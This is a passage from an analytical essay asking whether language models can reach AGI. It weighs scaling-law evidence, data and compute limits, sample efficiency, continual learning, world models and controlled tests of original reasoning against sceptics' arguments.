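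This is the most instructive of the in-principle arguments because it identifies a specific fault and tests it. How much the fault matters for large models is harder to say, since the networks tested were small by current standards and had to make the leap without writing anything down first. A model with a chain of thought can name the parent before it begins its answer. There is also some direct evidence of planning. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had already represented possible rhyming words for its end, and when the researchers suppressed one of these words, it wrote a line that ended with a different one. The training objective allows for such planning because later tokens depend on computations at earlier positions, so training adjusts those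 computations to improve later predictions. But Claude had also been trained further after pretraining, so the result does not show that next-token prediction alone is enough.

The experiments give a reason to train language models differently, but no reason to think they are a dead end, because the proposed remedies still produce language models. Teacherless training changes the objective, and the random strings change only the input. RLVR also departs from next-token training, since it scores the whole answer, but researchers dispute whether it adds abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

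### Bare models and systems

A bare model that must answer immediately has most of these limits. It cannot take back a wrong token, it has a fixed number of layers for working through dependent steps, and its training may have done little to encourage planning. A chain of thought eases all of these, and external memory removes the limit on how much the model can keep track of.

Errors still compound in a language-model system when it cannot reliably tell that it has gone wrong. This is a problem for long projects whose results nobody can check until the end, but much less of one for mathematics or programming. The data processing inequality applies to a system as strictly as to a model on its own, but only until the system makes an observation of its own, for example by ordering an experiment and reading the result. It is then no longer limited to what people had written down before the model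 was trained.

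## How much has scaling alone delivered, and can it continue?

Even if language models face no low theoretical limit, progress could still stall because each improvement costs more than the last. Many people who doubt that scaling will produce AGI make this argument, and we have measurements that bear on it.

### What ten times the computation buys

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

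loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The loss is the average penalty per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every word that people write. The estimated values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

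Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues found it best to raise N and D in roughly equal proportion. Ten times the computation therefore allows about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as many parameters and as much text. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the model they built to test their finding, and to larger versions of it.

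| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Excess over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ operations | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 10 times as much | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.088 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 29 per cent of the remaining excess, so halving the excess takes a hundredfold increase. These small gains add up over a long text. After the first tenfold increase, the network assigns a typical 1,000-token passage about 10³¹ times as much probability as before.

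The formula does not predict which abilities a model will have, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of an argument. If a better model raises that token's probability from 1 to 90 per cent, the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Long tasks also make gradual improvement look sudden, because errors compound. On a 50-step task, raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of success from about 0.5 to 61 per cent.

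OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's models. OpenAI measured them on its own code, so they can't be compared with those in the table. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at these levels. Further scaling may therefore bring new abilities even if the loss falls only slightly, but its defenders cannot promise that it will supply a particular missing one.

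### Signs of a limit

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) tried to convert Hoffmann's curve into scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each tenfold increase in computation, the fitted curve rises by 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ operations, 3 points at 10²⁶, and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

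But a test score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so any such curve must flatten, whether or not the models stop improving. Scores on MMLU, an older version of the test, have already flattened: GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores much above 93 are impossible without cheating because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Shukla also treats 90 per cent on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI, which puts Claude 4.1, one of the two models used to anchor the curve, roughly at the threshold already.

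The supply of text is a firmer limit. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and some repetition, and that companies would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By Hoffmann's rule, a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations would need all of that text, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens. The text may run out sooner than the rule suggests, because companies often train smaller models on more text than it recommends to make them cheaper to run.

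RLVR eases the shortage because it needs checkable problems rather than more prose, but it helps least where answers are hard to check. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that LLMs reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous formal structures. They propose building similar structures for other fields, such as networks of medical facts, and using them to generate training examples for small specialist models. This would change the training data and model size, but the specialists would still be language models.

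In 2025, sceptics most often cited the disappointment over two OpenAI models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* had already described reports in late 2024 that large training runs were going badly at all three leading companies. One of the two OpenAI models, code-named Orion and released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, reportedly improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. GPT-5 followed in August, and Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called it uneventful.

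*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 a year. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. GPT-5 was therefore almost two years' progress ahead of GPT-4, but only about three months' progress ahead of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. People who had been using o3 had good reason to find GPT-5 unremarkable, but that is not evidence that progress had stopped.

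GPT-5 also provides little evidence about whether larger pretraining runs work. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the company's figures, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception and a better test of scaling.

### The price of more reinforcement learning

If pretraining becomes too expensive, companies could put more computation into reinforcement learning instead. Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this would soon become unaffordable. He used OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, which show accuracy rising with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the chain of thought. The same gain in accuracy required either a chain of thought 100 times as long or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

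To compare this with pretraining, Ord used earlier studies suggesting that 1,000 times as much thinking improves a model about as much as 100 times as much pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. On these figures, a step of that size through reinforcement learning alone takes a million times the computation. Companies had already increased reinforcement learning by about that much, which took relatively little computation because they started from almost nothing. By 2025, however, xAI was using about as much computation for reinforcement learning on its model Grok 4 as for pretraining. Ord calculated that another million-fold increase would take a million data centres the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity production.

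This is a good reason not to extrapolate the gains of 2024 and 2025 as if reinforcement learning would keep needing little compute. But Ord took the slopes from a few charts and assumed the method would stay the same. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a million-fold increase would take six years, though it isn't clear that reinforcement learning becomes more efficient as quickly as pretraining does.

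Letting a model think longer takes more computation on every question. Belova and colleagues say that reasoning models use orders of magnitude more per query, and that running models now takes more energy than training them. That could limit how widely people use the best systems, even if companies can afford to train them.

### Where the recent gains came from

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki with the loss curve of Anthropic's models. His main point was that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison Kaplan drew from OpenAI's figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has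 a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

The larger pretraining effort put GPT-4.5 10 points ahead of GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning and long chains of thought achieved more, adding 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the original index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Another of its analyses dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models came out, so Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with their release.

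Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world at release. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the count includes reinforcement learning, but Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Kaplan wrote only "most", so the largest models may have used more.

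Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, many of the 2026 models used at most five times as much computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. Over three years, that would have the same effect as using about 216 times as much computation, far more than the increase of at most fivefold in training computation.

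The sixfold figure is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. The 2024 paper also concluded that growing computation had probably contributed more than better methods. Such estimates tend to attribute to methods any improvement that computation does not explain, including gains from better data. But even at 2.5-fold a year, three years of better methods are equivalent to about 16 times the computation, which is still more than five.

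Pretraining has also picked up again. OpenAI's pretraining losses fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computation. However, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens carry more text each, they are harder to predict, and a curve that isn't corrected for this would hide some of the progress between the two models. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. The change in tokens would not explain the differences among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came after it.

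This record supports the claim that scaling up pretraining is not enough, at least as a description of what companies found worth paying for between 2023 and 2025. It doesn't support the claim that language models are a dead end, because most of the improvements were better ways to train and run language models. A scaling curve applies to only one method, and Hoffmann's work shows how quickly a new method can replace it. Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, but outperformed it because Hoffmann's team trained a smaller network on more text.

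Sceptics can fairly answer that the recent run of better methods may not last, because a company cannot order discoveries the way it orders chips.

### Would the methods have worked without the scale?

Defenders of scaling reply instead that better methods would have achieved little on small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for pretraining in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale.

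They then extrapolated to the computation used in 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the rebalancing of parameters and text that Hoffmann's team proposed. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The many smaller improvements they tested, such as better ways of adjusting the parameters, gave less than a tenfold gain in total. The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, and it does not cover the later reasoning models.

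Reinforcement learning depends on scale because it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never succeeds at the task. According to Pachocki, OpenAI began training models to use a chain of thought because GPT-4 was already good at using one. The same training would probably have done little for GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent.

The figure for a finished model's training computation can also leave out the computation used to train larger models that helped to make it. Understanding AI cites a report by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and didn't release it but used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. So even if a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations,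 a company with only that much computation might not have been able to develop it.

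## Which other abilities are language models said to lack, and do they lack them?

Better methods could keep improving language models for years and still not give them an ability that general intelligence requires. Apart from original reasoning, the abilities sceptics most often name are learning from little experience, continuing to learn after training, and understanding the physical world. Any of these could be the missing ability in the sceptics' argument, so we have to ask of each whether AGI needs it and whether LLMs lack it.

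### Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Yann LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still operate only in selected areas.

The mileage is a poor measure of how much driving the cars needed to learn, because much of it comes from cars that could already drive. The teenager has also spent 16 years watching how things move. At 20 miles an hour, 200 million miles takes 10 million hours, which is 500,000 times as long as the driving lessons but only about 110 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo also uses a great deal of simulated driving, so the true gap may be much larger. But a driving system is not an LLM, and it has to run on a computer that fits in a car.

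Dwarkesh Patel makes a more relevant comparison in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

One reply is that evolution gave people their pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold it. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it could store at most 750 megabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution probably supplied something closer to a learning method and a set of goals, and the brain then learns its connections during life. If so, evolution explains why people learn efficiently, but the comparison with models is still fair, because the sceptic's claim was that people have a better learning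 method, wherever it came from.

Childhood is a better candidate for the human equivalent of pretraining. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked like what they were. Players finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the altered version. Adults evidently learn new games quickly because they already know a lot about objects. Patel estimates that counting everything a child sees and feels would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But he points out that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so most of those extra tokens cannot be essential.

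The fairest comparison is therefore between an adult and a trained model that are both learning something new, and LLMs do much better on this comparison. Since GPT-3 in 2020, they have been able to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and a current model can usually use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the manual once. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters.

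Patel's best evidence concerns skills that go beyond what a prompt can teach. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, even for tasks such as producing polished Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student tries a textbook exercise once or twice. This spending shows that more data is worth buying when a company sells the skill to millions of users, but not how little data a model could learn the skill from. Still, it would be surprising if companies spent billions of dollars a year on something they could easily do without.

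Larger models probably would not close the gap, even though the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, parameters and data contribute separate terms to the loss, so adding parameters can remove only the parameter term. Patel calculates that even a model with infinitely many parameters would need about a tenth of the data to reach the same loss. With the rounded constants given earlier, the data needed falls 8.6-fold for a model that balances parameters and data as the formula recommends, and 4.4-fold for Chinchilla itself, both far less than 50,000-fold. The calculation is strong evidence against closing the gap by scaling, but the formula describes a single method of training, so it does not show what a different way of training an LLM could do.

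Whether AGI needs human sample efficiency depends on the definition. *What General Intelligence Requires* defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire competence in any domain "given sufficient time and information", but also adopts François Chollet's view that intelligence is measured by how efficiently one acquires skills. These two standards conflict, because a learner that needs a million examples meets the first wherever a million examples exist but does badly on the second.

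For most paid work, the first is closer to what matters. A company can train a model very wastefully and spread the cost over billions of uses, which isn't possible when training one accountant. Inefficient learning does more harm where few examples exist, as with a rare disease or the habits of one particular customer. Patel suggests testing how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, and says that people are still far better at this.

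### Learning on the job

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. An LLM that spends a week on a project normally ends with the same parameters it started with. People learn much of their skill on the job, and a system that could not do so would fall short of AGI as defined here unless something else made up for it.

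Patel argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that users can teach an LLM only by improving its prompt. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No advice would be good enough. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts and choose clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and got better.

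When he rewrote models' bad paragraphs, their next suggestions were better, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, according to a later Dwarkesh Podcast article.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2025 essay that the difference between how people and models learn is one of degree. He argued that people also learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models, he said, are worse than people at judging their own work and gain less from each adjustment, but they are improving at both. He added that a little ordinary further training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that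 nobody had made this easy for customers to do.

The question has a convenient formal statement in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). Let θ be the model's parameters, s whatever the surrounding software stores between tasks, and e the latest experience. Learning is then an update

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

which should improve later performance without destroying useful abilities. An LLM with fixed parameters can still learn in this sense if s changes, for example by keeping notes. A bare model has no s, so Patel's objection applies most directly to bare models.

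#### Notes and long contexts

The simplest kind of memory is a long context, which lets the model reread everything that has happened. When the record grows too long, the software has the model replace it with a summary. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites Zahn and Chana, who measured a case in which such summarizing lost 60 per cent of the facts and silently dropped some instructions about how to behave.

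Engineers have built more elaborate memory systems, and *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests several of them on models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. One keeps the whole history, another gives the model a notepad to revise at each step, and another maintains a playbook that the model updates after every task. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of this sort, by Asawa and colleagues, leaving recent history in the context worked better than several purpose-built memories. In another study it covers, notes that an LLM kept rewriting helped at first, but as revisions accumulated, the model did worse than it did without notes.

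So writing things down doesn't guarantee learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends improving the memory and leaving the model unchanged, but even it says that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. This is the sceptics' strongest evidence on this point.

Some sceptics think that no memory of this type could be enough. Suppose a model has never encountered anything from some large branch of mathematics, and is given a textbook on it in its context. Nearly every sentence in the later chapters relies on concepts from the earlier ones. As a student reads the book over several months, her brain changes until the sentences that baffled her are obvious. The model's parameters stay the same, so it must work out the unfamiliar concepts afresh for every token, within a fixed number of layers. Defenders answer that the model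 can write explanations to itself in terms it already understands and build on those. It is still unknown whether such explanations could be enough for understanding an entire new field, and the theorems about chain of thought do not settle the question.

#### Changing the parameters

The older worry was that further training would make a network forget what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic interference. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, this has been less of an obstacle than people expected, because large pretrained networks forget much less than small ones. Companies already train one model in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the last. The remaining weakness is cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but LLMs don't yet benefit from their past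 learning as much as one would hope.

Several groups are now trying to move what a model learns in use into its parameters. In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described one method, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains. The model alternates between an "awake" phase, when it holds new information in short-term components, and an "asleep" phase, when it takes no input, copies that information into fresh long-term parameters and practises on examples it generates. The model learned a series of new languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary further training led to forgetting.

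Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model with 27 billion parameters inspect its graded answers to mathematics problems and edit its own parameters directly, without any training procedure. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that each of the eight consecutive sessions started from the original parameters, although the paper's abstract describes accuracy as only rising over them. The model ended five of the sessions by withdrawing its edit, and the gains from the other three did not accumulate. The experiment therefore shows that a model can repair itself, but not yet that it can build on what it learned in earlier sessions.

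Notes and parameter changes may also work better together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which changes a model's parameters, can improve how agents use their stored experience.

A cruder substitute is to retrain often. Replying to Patel's 2025 essay, a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario predicted that companies would add a weekly, and eventually daily, training run on recent work. A company could train one model on the experience of thousands of copies, whereas a person learns from one job at a time. This might be enough for skills that many customers share. It suits private knowledge less, because a firm may not want its habits and secrets in a model that its competitors use, and keeping a separate model for each customer costs more.

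### Do these abilities have to come first?

Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

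Patel still thinks that language models lack certain learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor, and that lacking these abilities does make models less productive. But he now thinks that a system without those abilities can help to invent one that has them.

Models now solve well-defined mathematical problems very quickly but show little sign of asking profound questions. Patel thinks this combination is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, which it can measure. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice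 as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February.

Patel discusses an objection from a reader named Cindy Wu, that somebody has to turn a vague goal such as "learns like a person" into a measure that a model cannot cheat, and that this is most of the work. He replies that good measures already exist, including loss on unseen text and speed at mastering a new game. He also paid for a study of pretraining between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. His answer is reasonable for pretraining but less convincing for the later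 stages of training, given how much companies spend on expert examples, as Patel himself emphasised in June.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that such a feedback loop is possible but doubts it will run very far. In a discussion that Patel published on 27 November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thought the chance was above 50 per cent and expected data inefficiency to "melt away" as research accelerated.

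They disagree about how much better algorithms can achieve with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil's example of a fast outcome is ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold acceleration. METR measured a twofold acceleration, on the tasks that suit AI best. So the evidence shows that AI speeds up research but doesn't establish whether the speed-up will compound, and Erdil's caution on that point seems justified. Still, a sceptic can no longer conclude that LLMs are a dead end just because they cannot learn on the job. If Patel is right, LLMs may largely design the first system that learns like a person, even though they don't learn that way themselves. That system might no longer be an LLM.

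### Understanding the physical world

A world model is an internal representation of how part of the world works, which a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. Sceptics argue that text describes the world in too little detail for a model to learn one. LeCun and others are building systems that learn from video and similar data instead. AGI needs some ability to predict physical consequences, because engineers and surgeons could not do their work without it. It needs to control a body only if physical skill counts as part of intelligence, and the definition used here covers only intellectual tasks.

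The classic evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model dates from 2022. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on the moves of Othello games, written as text, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to make predictions.

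Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks learned to give valid directions nearly every time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets, including some that passed over others. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the accuracy of one network fell from almost 100 to 67 per cent because it handled detours badly.

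The team checked for a coherent map in two ways. If two routes end at the same junction, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, it should identify a continuation that is possible from one but not the other. A network can fail both checks and still pass a test of ordinary directions, because most journeys don't expose its mistakes.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because whether a transformer learns a coherent model depends heavily on its training data. Vafa's team also tested Othello, and Brodsky reports in *How smart is machine intelligence?* that networks trained on random moves had a better grasp of the game than those trained on strategic play. Random games include many odd positions that good players avoid. High scores on familiar cases therefore do not prove that a transformer has learned a coherent model.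 Brodsky also quotes an IBM executive who takes the findings to mean that LLMs cannot reason deductively. The team's most relevant test of this claim used logic puzzles about who sits where. LLMs such as GPT-4 did well on conventional tests with these puzzles, but the team's own checks showed that their grasp of the possible seatings was less coherent than it appeared. This is a sign that LLMs deduce unreliably rather than that they cannot deduce.

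In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A system with no usable model of physical cause and effect could hardly do that. But Astra was far from reliable, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real robots difficult to control, such as worn joints and objects that slip.

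People remain well ahead of AI at physical work. Patel notes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that someone can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI complex, open-ended physical work. The hardware can clearly do more when a person controls it, so the limitation is mostly in the AI. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed during 2027, and to beat any video game sold on Steam, which would publicly test both physical skill and quick learning.

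### A measure of general work

If these gaps prevented LLM-based systems from doing real work, the systems should do badly on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

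The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can do only what a multiple-choice test measures. But the agents still fell short on most projects, and the index covers work that favours them. Each project comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that depend on talking to the client, teamwork or physical work. Because every project is separate, the index also cannot measure whether an agent would improve over repeated jobs for the same client, as Patel wants a video editor to do.

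## What would count as original reasoning, and what do controlled tests find?

A freelancer could finish most of the projects in that index without having an original idea, so the objection that language models only recombine what they have read needs separate tests. Those tests need a standard for originality, because people call many things original, from a sum nobody has done before to the invention of calculus.

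### Degrees of originality

| What is new | A human example |
|---|---|
| The answer | Multiplying two 20-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before |
| The combination of known methods | Eratosthenes estimating the size of the Earth by applying ordinary geometry to the angle of the noon sun in two cities |
| The method | Georg Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891, which proves that some infinite sets are larger than others |
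| A concept that other people go on to use | Évariste Galois's idea of a group, from around 1830, now basic to algebra and physics |

Original reasoning here means reaching a correct, non-trivial result that is not in the training data and does not follow from routinely applying a method found there. A new answer alone is not enough, since a pocket calculator can produce one. The minimum that qualifies is a new combination of known methods.

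The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that the old rules excluded. These kinds do not match the table exactly, since a new method may come from exploring or from transforming, and some combinations are harder to find than most new methods. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A student who rediscovers Cantor's argument without having heard of it has still reasoned originally. Similarly, an idea is new to an LLM if it was not in the training data. Outsiders can seldom check this because companies rarely publish the data.

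Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes proving something new from originating a concept. Many non-trivial statements are unproved, and a system could prove some of them without thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting. When asked whether AI solutions to open problems had changed his mind, he said they had changed it very little. He would be surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from LLMs' reasoning and building theories on them.

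The distinction is fair, but we should apply it to people too. Most mathematicians never introduce a concept that others adopt, and most people never prove anything new. If failing to originate concepts showed that a model cannot reason, it would show the same about nearly everyone. But AGI means being able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, which includes what Galois did. We should compare models with ordinary people to learn whether they reason originally at all, and with the best people to learn whether they have reached AGI.

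### Familiar sums, slightly changed

In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test of whether models work through school arithmetic or recall it. They turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than the originals, and their scores varied between versions.

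Another version added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total of 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent for o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Mirzadeh's team concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

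Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that much of the variation between sets could be luck. A model with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will usually score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100. They also noted that the templates tended to generate larger numbers than the original questions, which made the arithmetic harder.

Luck cannot explain the effect of the irrelevant remarks, but people make similar mistakes. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was, and 76 of the children worked out an age from the numbers. They had learned that every number in a school problem matters, and a model trained on school problems may well learn the same. This is a real fault, but nobody took it as proof that the children could not reason.

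### Puzzles that get longer

Several of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025, with Parshin Shojaee as first author. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise a step at a time, and a simulator checked every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

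The models that wrote a chain of thought did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty but no better on easy ones, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Even when the researchers supplied a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of discs.

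In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took this as confirming his view, held since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80 per cent of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never, whereas Herbert Simon had solved the problem with AI in 1957. Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but he argues that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer.

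It is reasonable to want AGI to carry out a known algorithm for 255 moves without a mistake, but doing so takes almost no originality, and a great mathematician might well fail at it.

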